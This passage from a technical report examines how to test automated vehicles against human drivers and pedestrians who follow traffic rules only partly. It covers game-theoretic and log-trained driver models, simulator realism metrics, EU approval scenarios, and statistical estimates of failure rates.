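When the angle φ is 0 degrees, only the driver's own reward counts. At 45 degrees both people's rewards count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other person's counts. Suppose a driver on a motorway could slow down to let another car merge, which would delay her by 2 seconds and save the other driver 5 seconds. If rewards are measured in seconds and driving on counts as zero, the utility of yielding is −2 cos(φ) + 5 sin(φ). She yields if this is positive, which requires tan(φ) to exceed 0.4, so φ must be above about 22 degrees.

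The merging driver faces a decision too, and his best choice depends on hers. He should move over if he expects her to yield, and otherwise wait for the next gap. Solving a game-theoretic model of the merge means finding a pair of choices in which neither driver would do better by changing only their own. Schwarting and colleagues solved such games while estimating each driver's angle from their driving so far. They reported that including the angle reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25 percent.

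The model is useful to testers because it gives reasons for partial compliance. A simulated driver at 30 degrees lets the car merge when this delays her by 2 seconds, but not when it delays her by 4, and a tester can populate a road with drivers at different angles. The weakness is that a driver's angle is hard to separate from her circumstances. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*, object to labelling drivers as altruists or egoists from driving data, because how people drive depends heavily on how urgent their trip is. Suppose the driver is late and each of her own seconds matters three times as much. A 2-second delay then counts as 6, and the angle she needs in order to yield rises to about 50 degrees. A driver at 35 degrees who would normally yield now refuses, and an observer who didn't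 know she was late would conclude that her angle was below 22.

Wang, Yu and colleagues prefer to count violations of right of way. They give each road user an area of road to which he or she has an absolute right, and record a violation whenever a car intrudes on someone else's area. This avoids guessing at motives, but it works better for scoring behaviour than for generating it, because a count of past intrusions can't be used to decide when a simulated driver should commit the next one.

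### Inferring what drivers want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the same idea to more than two rewards. It starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features such as speed, comfort, distance from other cars and legality, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the recorded paths become more probable than the alternatives. The simulated drivers then act on these weights, including in situations absent from the recordings.

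Many different weights can explain the same behaviour, and rule-breaking makes this ambiguity worse. If a driver rolls through a stop sign and saves three seconds, the algorithm can explain this by giving legality less weight than the time saved, but the driver may not have seen the sign. The two explanations fit the recording equally well, but they predict opposite behaviour when a car is coming from the side. A driver who trades legality for time will stop for the car, while one who missed the sign will not. Only the second driver poses much danger to the automated car, and a simulation that treats every violation as a preference leaves him out.

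A recent related method lets testers set the weights directly. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe each simulated driver by four numbers, for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration, and train a model to produce driving that fits them. The numbers are settings, judged by whether changing one changes the behaviour it is named after. The researchers explicitly do not claim to have recovered anyone's true motives.

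Speed and acceleration responded strongly to their settings. The speed setting rewards lower speeds, and an early version of the model maximised that reward by bringing 76 percent of the simulated road users to a standstill. The final version kept 95 percent of the recorded speed. The setting for keeping to the road improved its own training score but made no useful difference to whether cars left the road. Lu and colleagues had predicted this order of difficulty, because speed gives the model a signal at every moment, while collisions and similar events are rare. This is a problem for testers interested in partial compliance, since the violations that matter most are usually the rare ones.

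A similar problem appears in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which tests driving software against several kinds of simulated traffic. Its "aggressive" drivers generally drive faster and overtake more, but in some scenes neither the aggressive nor the cautious drivers behave as intended. Testers should therefore check how the simulated drivers actually behaved before reporting that a car coped with aggressive ones.

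### Models that learn from driving logs

The most realistic simulated traffic now comes from models that imitate driving logs without an explicit theory of what drivers want. Many work like language models, dividing motion into short pieces, often half a second long, and predicting each road user's next piece from the map, the traffic lights and what everyone has just done. Wang, Xiang and colleagues describe a vocabulary of 2,048 such pieces and a training set of 486,995 scenes. These models learn hesitations, late merges and rolling stops without anyone programming them.

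Models trained on recorded driving also learn mistakes in the record. Suppose a car brakes for an obstacle that the recording vehicle can't see. In the log, the car appears to stop for nothing, and a model trained on many such scenes will learn that cars sometimes do this. In a simulation, where nothing is hidden, the model then produces inexplicable stops and further errors. Wang, Xiang and colleagues measured the effect on several simulators, then added a filter called CRAFT that steers the simulator away from actions likely to end in a collision or a violation.

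| Traffic | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with a rule violation | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 5.2% | 20.7% | not scored |
| SMART simulator | 15.1% | 38.8% | 0.763 |
| CAT-K simulator | 15.7% | 36.5% | 0.765 |
| SMART with filter | 11.9% | 25.9% | 0.719 |
| CAT-K with filter | 10.8% | 26.6% | 0.719 |

Real cars don't crash in one in 20 nine-second scenes, so most of the recorded "collisions" are presumably measurement errors, such as boxes drawn slightly too large around parked cars. Even so, without the filter, the simulated drivers break rules in almost twice as many scenes as the recorded ones. A tester who used these simulated drivers to represent partial compliance would get a lot of rule-breaking that comes from the model rather than from people.

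The last column is more surprising because the realism score fell even though the filter brought violations and collisions closer to the recorded rates. This is due to how the score works.

### How the Sim Agents Challenge measures realism

The score comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic simulators. Each simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and must produce 32 eight-second continuations. The organisers use these to estimate how probable the real continuation was. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists three groups of measurements: motion (speed, acceleration and turning), interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision) and position on the map (distance to the road edge and driving off the road).

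For each measurement, the organisers sort the simulated values into bins and find the share that fall in the same bin as the recorded value. If half of the simulations fall in the same bin as the recorded speed at one moment and an eighth do at the next, the score for these two moments is the geometric mean, √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25. The overall score is a weighted sum of the scores for all the measurements, averaged over scenes, and runs from 0 to 1.

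On the official 2025 ranking, as Lu and colleagues report it, a model that moves everyone at constant speed scores 0.399. SMART-R1, the simulator presented in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), leads with 0.7855, just ahead of TrajTok at 0.7852. The recorded traffic scores 0.833. SUMO's hand-written drivers scored 0.653 under the 2024 rules. In May 2026 Ahmadi and colleagues reported 0.7867 for their own simulator, but they compared entries from several years and assumed that all of them had a perfect score on traffic-light violations. Earlier editions of the challenge did not measure these violations, so simulated vehicles could run red lights without any direct penalty.

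The leading scores are now very close together, and Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the metric is inadequate. A simulator loses very little on this metric by leaving out rare violations. Suppose someone runs a red light in one scene out of 1,000, and a simulator never produces a red-light runner. Even if it scored zero on that scene and lost nothing on the other 999, its average would fall by at most 0.001. A developer could make up that loss with a tiny improvement in how smoothly cars accelerate.

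A high realism score doesn't rule out too many violations either. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation* reports that the simulators with the most rule-breaking score higher than the filtered ones, and argues that the score rewards staying close to the recorded paths, including stops whose cause the camera missed. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model that imitates human logs gets the best realism score in the comparison, 0.755, but has a worse collision rate than agents that learned mainly by driving against copies of themselves. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes an extreme case under the 2024 scoring rules, in which the recording contains a collision and a simulator that reproduces it therefore scores better than one whose drivers all avoid it.

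That last result is more reasonable than it sounds. A simulator meant to imitate people should produce the occasional collision, because drivers who never crash are unrealistic. But one recording can't show whether collisions should happen in one such scene in ten or one in a million, and the score barely measures such frequencies.

Ranjan and colleagues therefore treat stability over long runs, realistic traffic flow and realistic safety behaviour at junctions as separate objectives, and cite earlier work showing that a model can predict paths accurately and still run red lights. In a 4,000-second simulation, their own model produced 5 red-light violations, while two versions of an earlier model produced 169 and 175. However, both models learned from traffic generated by SUMO, whose simulated drivers obey the signals. The lower count shows that the newer model imitates those drivers better,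 but not that it runs red lights as often as people do.

A more direct check compares the simulation with records of the rare events themselves. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) warns that simulated traffic can look realistic on average and still have the wrong rate of dangerous events, which are scarce in ordinary driving data. Its method assigns each type of human error a probability and estimates how much that error contributes to each type of crash. It then adjusts the probabilities to minimize the total gap between simulated and recorded crash frequencies. To keep this solvable, it assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes that result from it.

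This is an improvement because it uses evidence that the realism score ignores, but it still can't identify violations that ended harmlessly. Drivers who often run red lights but nearly always check first could cause as many crashes as drivers who rarely run them but never check. An automated car would need to treat the two groups differently, and the tester couldn't tell from crash records alone which group is on the road. To find out, the tester would need observations like those at the start of this section, made at junctions similar to those in the test. The frequency of the violation also determines how much weight its scenario gets in the risk estimate.

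### Assuming a worst case instead of predicting

Every model so far tries to say what other people will probably do. Some safety rules avoid this by stating the worst behaviour that a car must be ready for. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017, a car following another must keep at least this gap:

minimum gap = distance covered before braking + own braking distance − braking distance of the car in front

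The rule sets the minimum gap for the worst case within fixed limits. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). In the worst case, the following car takes half a second to respond, speeds up at 2 metres per second squared (m/s²) during that time, and then brakes at only 4 m/s², while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The following car covers 10.3 metres before it brakes and another 55.1 metres while braking. The car in front stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is about 40 metres. The calculation involves no probabilities, and the cars can't collide if everyone stays within the limits.

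Suppose the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s², which a good car can do on a dry road. She stops in 20 metres, the gap is 5 metres too short, and in the worst case the following car hits her at about 23 kilometres an hour. The following car would avoid the crash by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, so exceeding a limit doesn't automatically cause a collision, but the guarantee against one no longer holds. Under RSS the following car would not be to blame, since it kept the required distance, so a tester who recorded only blame would miss the crash.

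IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, sets out which assumptions a safety model should make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of others, such as how fast they may be travelling and how hard they may brake. The standard does not give values for these limits, so someone else has to choose them, as with the three-second stop.

Compliance data can at least show when a modelling assumption is indefensible. Suppose an automated car needs 4 seconds to turn across oncoming traffic on a 30 mph road. If it assumes that oncoming drivers keep to the limit, it needs a gap of 54 metres. But a driver doing 40 mph covers 72 metres in that time, so if the car turned into a 60-metre gap, the driver would have to brake to avoid a crash. Such speeding is foreseeable, since 43 percent of British drivers exceed the limit on free-flowing roads of this kind. Allowing for 60 mph would cover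 nearly everyone, but the car would then need a gap of 107 metres and might wait for minutes at a busy junction.

Wang, Yu and colleagues make a related objection to what they call "responsibility-first" approaches. They argue that people commonly run red lights, and that an automated car must still avoid hitting a pedestrian who has no right to be there. RSS does require a car to avoid a crash when it can do so without causing another, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis, but it affects how a car should be tested. A car that passes against participants who all stay within its assumed limits has shown that it follows its own safety model. The tester should also include participants who exceed those limits and report their results separately, stating how far they exceeded the limits and how severe any collision was.

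### When people learn that the car always yields

Another drawback of wide safety margins is that people may start to take advantage of them. At the zebra crossing described above, vehicles failed to give way about a third of the time, and hardly any pedestrians stepped out without waiting for a reaction. Their caution makes sense as long as the next driver might not stop.

A simple calculation shows how this could change. Suppose stepping out saves a pedestrian 10 seconds if the car yields, and she considers a near miss as bad as losing 200 seconds. If the car fails to yield with probability p, stepping out is worthwhile when 10(1 − p) is greater than 200p, so p must be below 4.8 percent. She therefore waits if p is 34 percent, but steps out if she knows that a driverless car practically always stops. Millard-Ball reached this conclusion with a game-theoretic model in *Pedestrians, Autonomous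 Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), predicting that pedestrians could act with impunity around cautious automated vehicles, which would then move slowly through cities.

The prediction assumes that people can tell which cars are automated. If they can't, they respond to how the average car behaves. With the numbers above, and if human drivers still fail to yield 34 percent of the time, about 86 percent of traffic would have to be automated before stepping out became worthwhile. Today's robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors, so pedestrians can adapt to them long before they reach that share of traffic.

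Experimental evidence on how people behave around driverless cars is thin and inconclusive. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume, so that the car appeared to drive itself, and observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Most dealt with it smoothly. The exceptions were people who were about to step out when the car moved into the crosswalk. This counts against the idea that people behave recklessly as soon as they see an empty driver's seat. It provides little evidence about adaptation, because a person who meets such a car once has had no chance to learn that it always yields.

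Some indirect evidence points the other way. The focus-group paper reports a study in which drivers approached a crossing faster and slowed less gradually when the pedestrian had not made eye contact with them, so people on the road evidently adjust to what they think the other person will do. The Wall Street Journal described Waymo's cars in 2025 as having become markedly more assertive, which also fits the prediction. But that is a change in the cars, and a company might make it simply because timid driving annoys passengers. Better evidence would come from measuring how pedestrians behave at the same crossings before a robotaxi service arrives and a year or two later, separately for robotaxis and ordinary cars.

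Until someone has those counts, a simulator trained on older recordings will represent people who have not yet adapted, and so will a language model that plays the customer in a test of a software assistant. A tester can still find out how much this matters by raising the share of pedestrians who step out without waiting, in steps from the observed 2 percent to 50 percent, and noting when the car begins to brake dangerously hard or stops getting through the junction. Adaptation is unlikely to change the test result if the car copes at 50 percent. But if it fails at 5 percent, the result may not hold beyond the first year of service, and the tester should repeat the roadside count soon after the cars arrive.

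## Choosing test scenarios and estimating the failure rate

The most direct way to find out how often an automated car fails is to drive it on real roads and count the failures, but serious failures are so rare that this takes an enormous amount of driving. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death before a tester could be 95 percent confident that its death rate was no higher than this. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this kind of calculation well known. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the conclusion that proving safety by mileage takes millions or billions of miles.

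The largest operator could now drive that distance. If each of nearly 4,000 robotaxis drove 150 miles a day, the fleet would cover 300 million miles in about 500 days. But the operator would get the evidence only after the cars were on the road, and it would have changed the software several times while collecting it. Most developers therefore also use scenario-based testing, in which they pick situations that seem likely to matter, run each one many times, mostly in simulation, and combine the results. This requires much less driving, but the result depends on who picked the situations and how.

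### Building the list of scenarios

StreetWise, a method and database from the Dutch research organisation TNO, shows how the procedure works. It starts with the ODD, the conditions for which the system was designed. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) compares the ODD with the target operational domain, the conditions the car will actually meet. The two rarely match. A robotaxi designed for city streets at any hour will sooner or later meet a crowd leaving a fireworks display, even if its ODD doesn't mention crowds.

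The next step is to collect scenarios from roadside cameras, drones or cars with sensors. StreetWise works from a list of the objects around the car, with each object's type, position, speed and heading, which takes about a hundredth of the storage that the raw images would. Software tags simple activities in these lists, such as braking or changing lane, then looks for combinations of tags that make up a scenario. One stretch of driving often contains several scenarios. When another vehicle overtakes the car in a tunnel, for example, overtaking, tunnel and cut-in scenarios all occur within a few seconds. Experts add scenarios that the recordings lack, such as ones from accident records.

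Each scenario then needs parameter ranges. For cut-ins, these might be the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. The recordings show how common each value is, but the tester must still decide how extreme a value to include. European and United Nations rules on lane-keeping systems require a car to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and de Gelder and colleagues turn the word "foreseeable" into an equation:

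exposure × share of cases outside the tested range = threshold

Suppose cut-ins happen five times an hour and the tester decides to ignore anything that happens less than once in 1,000 hours. The range must then include all but one in 5,000 cut-ins. The tester still has to choose the threshold, but others can see it and object.

A range this wide usually extends beyond the recorded cases. StreetWise can extrapolate using extreme value theory, which fits a curve to only the most extreme observations. This works if the unrecorded cases are more extreme versions of the recorded ones. It's less convincing for human error, because a driver who cuts in without seeing the car beside him is behaving differently from one who knowingly cuts in tightly.

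The tester draws concrete cases from these ranges and decides where to run each one. The European research project SUNRISE, which built its framework on a United Nations proposal, divides the cases between simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can run many cases quickly and safely, while physical tests check whether the simulation is accurate. If a test cannot be run in one setting, the framework reassigns it to another.

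Each organisation tends to collect scenarios in its own region and format. SUNRISE therefore also developed a shared interface that lets a tester search several databases at once, as described in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025). A follow-up project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well selected scenarios represent a given ODD.

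Finally, the tester combines the results into an estimate of risk. After approval, the operator monitors the cars and adds any new scenarios to the database. The accounts of StreetWise and SUNRISE come from people who helped build them, so they are better evidence of how the procedure is meant to work than of how well it predicts crashes. The StreetWise report illustrates its risk estimate with an adaptive cruise control system in three common scenarios, using at most 60 hours of driving data, which is a far easier case than a robotaxi at a four-way stop.

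### The scenarios in European law

The European Commission's 2022 regulation sets a minimum list of test scenarios, with numerical values, for manufacturers seeking approval in the European Union. A manufacturer that departs from those values must document its reasons and show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

The rule on cut-ins is the most detailed. It uses time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed. An automated vehicle must avoid the collision if, when the other vehicle has moved 30 centimetres into its lane, the time to collision is more than a minimum. The regulation's published values match this formula:

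minimum time to collision = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed difference and β is the automated vehicle's maximum braking, normally 6 metres per second squared (m/s²). The vehicle has ρ = 0.1 seconds to begin braking and τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. If it is travelling 30 kilometres an hour (km/h) faster than the car cutting in, the minimum is 0.94 seconds, a gap of just under 8 metres. The regulation assumes gentler braking of 2.4 m/s² for a bus with standing passengers, which raises the minimum to 1.9 seconds, or about 16 metres. At this speed difference, a car must avoid a collision when someone cuts in 10 metres ahead, but a bus with standing passengers need not. The rule applies in any weather, but only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

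The regulation requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid any pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h and any cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h, provided nothing hides them. If something does, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The 5 km/h limit covers walking, but someone running for a bus may move twice as fast. If the vehicle can no longer avoid a collision, it may switch to reducing the harm only where the manufacturer can show that this is safer.

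When an automated vehicle turns across or into traffic that has right of way, the other drivers should ideally not have to slow down. If they do, the regulation assumes that they react within 1.5 seconds and brake at no more than 3 m/s². Under these assumptions, a driver at 50 km/h would need 53 metres to stop, and one at 65 km/h would need 81 metres.

The approval authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, which simulation can't replace. Cut-ins and crossing pedestrians are tested on a track, and junctions and national traffic rules on real roads. The road tests include "signal lights and/or stop instructed by a road safety officer", which leaves open whether an officer has to appear. Even with an officer present, a single successful stop would not have revealed the fault behind the Waymo recall described earlier, where the car stopped correctly and then moved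 off when other traffic hid the officer.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules and, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), entered into force on 24 March 2026. It leaves the values above unchanged and mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, where a car drives itself to and from a parking space. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with anyone or anything cutting in, crossing or standing in its path, with no minimum time to collision. The tests place an object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. However, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Authorities should look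 closely at that choice, because a strict collision rule doesn't protect a child smaller than the object in the test.

None of these tests produces a failure rate. Braking for a cyclist on a test track shows that a car can do so, but not how often it will fail. The 2022 regulation leaves the manufacturer to set a target for the remaining risk, and gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. Showing that a car meets that figure from driving data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death.

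### Adding up the risk

The residual risk is the sum, over all classes of scenario, of how often the class occurs and how likely the car is to fail when it does:

residual risk = Σ (exposure × failure probability)

"Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other event the tester wants to count. StreetWise also multiplies by the probability of injury, so a scraped bumper counts for less than a high-speed crash. The following figures are invented.

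| Scenario | Encounters per million km | Failure probability | Failures per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-in | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Driver running a red light | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Total | | | 0.003 |

Red-light runners make up only 0.2 percent of the encounters but two-thirds of the risk. If they are really three times as common, with six encounters per million km, the total risk more than doubles to 0.007, even though the car is the same. The risk depends on how often other people run red lights, so an estimate from one city may not hold in another.

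In practice the tester has to estimate the failure probabilities from test runs. If the true probability is θ, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of θ at which this chance falls to 5 percent, since any larger value would make a clean record even less likely. This bound is about 3/n, so showing that the car fails at most once in 1,000 encounters with red-light runners takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the tester would need roughly 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

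The runs must also be independent draws from the situations that the claim covers. Three thousand runs at one simulated junction, each with a slightly different approach speed, provide little evidence about other junctions. The bound holds only if the software stays the same, so after a developer fixes a failure, the earlier runs no longer strictly count unless there is a good argument that the fix changed nothing else.

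Spending most of the test budget on dangerous scenarios can leave too few runs for common ones, which need many tests even when each one is easy, because the bound on failures per million km rises with how often a scenario occurs. After 3,000 clean runs, the tester can say that red-light runners, met twice per million km, cause at most 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 failures per million km. For ordinary cut-ins, met 1,000 times per million km, the same number of clean runs gives a bound of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 failure per million km, which is 500 times as high. Cut-ins probably cause far fewer failures than that, but it takes about 1 million clean runs to show that they cause no more than 0.003 per million km.

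Exposure estimates have the same statistical problem. Sixty hours of driving at 50 km/h covers 3,000 km. At the rate in the table, a tester would expect to see 0.006 red-light runners over that distance. If the tester sees none, the upper bound on the rate is three in 3,000 km, or 1,000 per million km, which is 500 times the true rate. De Gelder and colleagues accept that exposure estimates for very rare scenarios may have to rely on expert knowledge. For rule-breaking, roadside cameras at a few junctions would often be better, since they can record thousands of drivers a day.

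The sum also assumes that no encounter belongs to two classes. StreetWise's categories can overlap, so the sum may count some failures twice. De Gelder and colleagues point out that this overestimates the total, which is safer than underestimating it.

### Making rare failures happen more often

Most random simulated traffic is uneventful. With the invented figures, a tester would have to simulate 2.5 million encounters to meet 5,000 red-light runners. Importance sampling avoids this by making the rare behaviour more common in the test and then correcting for it:

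estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the scenario in run i, and fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. The scenario has probability p on real roads and q in the test. Suppose red-light runners appear in half of the test runs instead of 0.2 percent. Each failure involving one then counts as 0.002/0.5 = 0.004 of a failure. If 10,000 runs include 5,000 red-light runners and the car fails five times, the estimate is 5 × 0.004 / 10,000, or two failures per million encounters. At about 1,000 encounters per million km, this is 0.002 failures per million km, as in the table. This estimate takes 10,000 runs instead of 2.5 million.

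Feng and colleagues extended this idea to traffic with many cars in a 2021 paper in *Nature Communications*. Their simulated drivers behave naturally most of the time, and the method raises the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre only at moments when it could cause a crash. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, they used reinforcement learning to train the simulated drivers only on those critical moments, and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

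The weak point is p, which comes from a model of human behaviour. If red-light runners are three times as common as the model assumes, each failure should count as 0.012, and the estimate is a third of what it should be. Running more tests narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct this mistake. The estimate can also be unstable if the test makes some behaviour too rare. When a behaviour occurs in 1 percent of real encounters but only 0.01 percent of test runs, each failure involving it counts 100 times, so the result depends heavily on whether the behaviour appears in the test. If the simulated drivers never do it, the estimate leaves out every failure it would have caused.

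Unwritten rules make p harder to specify. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, note that Feng and colleagues treat traffic as a Markov process, in which what people do next depends only on the current situation. But at a four-way stop, whose turn it is depends on who arrived first, and a snapshot of four stationary cars doesn't show that. A tester would have to add the order of arrival, and any waving, to the description of the situation.

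Testers can sometimes correct for a wrong p without repeating the simulations. De Gelder and colleagues do this by using importance sampling to recalculate the collision probability with different driving data. If a new roadside count shows three times as many red-light runners, the tester can change the weights and have a new estimate within minutes. This works only for behaviour that was in the test runs, which is a good reason to include behaviour that seems unlikely.

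Zhou and colleagues avoid p because, they argue, the data needed to estimate it is often too incomplete for a reliable crash rate. They instead measure what share of all possible scenarios is dangerous for a given car, regardless of how likely each scenario is. They report that for very safe cars this ranks the vehicles in about the same order as a crash rate would, and they used it to rank the adaptive cruise control of six production models. But the share depends on the range of scenarios the tester includes. If all the dangerous cases involve gaps under 10 metres, extending the maximum gap tested from 50 to 100 metres halves the dangerous share without making the car any safer. The method can help a buyer compare two cars, but a regulator who wants to know how many people will get hurt still needs to know how often each scenario occurs.

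Adversarial search also leaves out probabilities, but its purpose is to find faults before release, which it does well. An algorithm varies the scenario, keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a crash, and repeats until the car fails. The search doesn't give a failure rate because the algorithm looks for failures, and the number it finds may depend more on the algorithm than on the car. It may also find crashes that no car could have avoided, such as when a driver cuts in two metres ahead and brakes hard. The European cut-in formula can help filter these out by separating collisions that braking could have prevented from those it couldn't.

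### Scenarios or mileage

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing lacks a statistical foundation. Testers often stop when they have covered some list of scenarios, but this doesn't tell them how much risk remains. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real use, and stopping when the remaining risk is acceptable. In the invented example, the tester would continue until the sum of exposure times the upper bound, taken over all classes, fell below the target.

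Picking difficult scenarios may not always find the faults that matter. A study of large IBM software systems found that more than 60 percent of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal use. A tester could fix dozens of these without making the system noticeably more reliable, while ordinary use would quickly expose the faults that cause failures every few years.

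To compare the two approaches, Zhao and colleagues imagine a car with a single fault, which the developer removes if a test reveals it. The following numbers are invented to fit their model. There are 100 scenario classes and a budget of 1,000 tests, and the fault affects 1 percent of the cases in one class. A scenario-based tester who divides the budget equally runs 10 tests in that class and has a 10 percent chance of finding the fault. A tester who samples real driving meets each class as often as it occurs, so the chance is 1 percent if the affected class makes up 0.1 percent of driving and 86 percent if it makes up 20 percent. The approaches do equally well when the class makes up 1 percent of driving, because that is also its share of the scenario-based tester's budget.

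The result is correct, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to scenario-based testing. It assumes that testers divide their budget equally among the classes, which few would do if they knew that one class made up a fifth of all driving. It also gives both approaches the same number of tests, although simulating a cut-in costs much less than finding one on the road. The result still shows why developers should use both approaches, since scenario tests are better at finding faults in situations that are rare in traffic, such as those caused by people breaking rules, while mileage is better at finding faults in everyday driving that nobody thought to test.

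All of this assumes that a car fails as often in simulation as it does on the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the failure rate in both and checking whether the difference is within a chosen tolerance. In their invented example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4 percent) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25 percent). The simulator fails the check because the probability that the rates differ by no more than two percentage points is 83 percent, and they require 95. They improve the simulator until it passes, then run 50,000 more simulated scenarios. They estimate with 90 percent confidence that the real near-miss rate is between 0.7 and 5.0 percent.

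However, the 500 road scenarios alone give a range of 2.1 to 4.7 percent at the same confidence level. Adding the 50,000 simulated runs makes the estimate less precise, because the tolerance of two percentage points widens the range at both ends. Zhao and colleagues say that a smaller tolerance would help, and they present the example only as a demonstration. But certifying a smaller tolerance requires more road tests, which the simulator was meant to reduce. For failures as rare as one in 1,000, a tolerance of two percentage points would be 20 times the rate being measured. A simulator can therefore be very useful for finding faults long before anyone can trust it to estimate how often they occur.

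### What a passed test shows

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They argue that many test methods fail cars for crashes that no car could have avoided, or pass cars that may not have responded to the situation at all. For example, a car that drives through a green light without changing speed passes, but it might have done the same on red. They conclude that current methods can't provide strong enough guarantees of an autopilot's essential properties.

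Li and colleagues mainly question two properties that testers usually assume when they infer one result from another. The first, which they call rationality, means that a car that handles a difficult case will also handle an easier one. But a car that brakes successfully when someone cuts in 8 metres ahead might change lanes instead at 12 metres and hit a motorcycle. The second, determinacy, means that a car able to complete a manoeuvre from the start can also complete it from any point along the way. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that most lacked these properties.

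This is a serious problem for any approval process that tests a few values and assumes the results for the rest. European authorities choose combinations of speed, distance and road curvature for their tests, and the manufacturer must show that the car is also safe in conditions the authorities didn't test. If the car is not rational in this sense, a pass at 60 km/h doesn't show that it would pass at 40 km/h. Commercial systems may be more consistent than the open ones, but a tester can check this with little effort by including some easy cases among the hard ones.

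This criticism doesn't apply to the 3/n bound, because the bound doesn't infer one case from another. It only requires that the tester draw cases at random from the situations the car will meet. A car that fails unpredictably at 12 metres will fail in some share of random cut-ins, and the bound limits that share. Li and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to prefer random sampling to a few hand-picked values, although random sampling needs far more runs.

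Their view of which tests are fair is harder to accept for an agent that works among people who follow rules only partly. They limit their study to normal operating conditions, in which all other road users obey the traffic rules, and give simulated drivers who aggressively break those rules as an example of what makes a test unfair. They are right that a crash no car could avoid shouldn't count as a fault. But a driver can break the law without making a crash unavoidable. A car can usually avoid someone who rolls through a stop sign at walking pace, and a test without such drivers would leave out a common part of the car's work. Testers should exclude cases that are physically impossible for the car to handle, but shouldn't exclude a case just because someone in it breaks the law.

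### Coverage and the situations missing from the list

Testers often report coverage, the extent to which a set of scenarios addresses the operational design domain (ODD). *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews six kinds of scenario metric, including coverage, criticality (how dangerous a scenario is) and completeness (whether a scenario's description contains everything relevant).

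Coverage figures depend heavily on how the tester divides up the possibilities. In the rolling-stop example from the beginning of this report, the arrival gap ranges from zero to three seconds and the rolling speed from 5 to 15 km/h. With steps of one second and 5 km/h, there are six combinations, so six tests, one for each combination, give 100 percent coverage. With steps of 0.1 seconds and 1 km/h, there are 300 combinations, and the same six tests give 2 percent coverage. Anyone who reports a coverage figure should therefore also report the step sizes.

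A more fundamental problem is that coverage only counts situations that somebody can describe. For example, when the driver at the four-way stop waves the automated car on, StreetWise's object list would include her position, speed and heading but not her hand, so the software would tag her car as standing still. It would apply the same tag to a driver who is looking at her phone and may pull out at any moment. The automated car should accept the first driver's offer and be wary of the second driver, but the database treats them as the same scenario. A tester could therefore cover this scenario completely without checking whether the car can distinguish between the two drivers.

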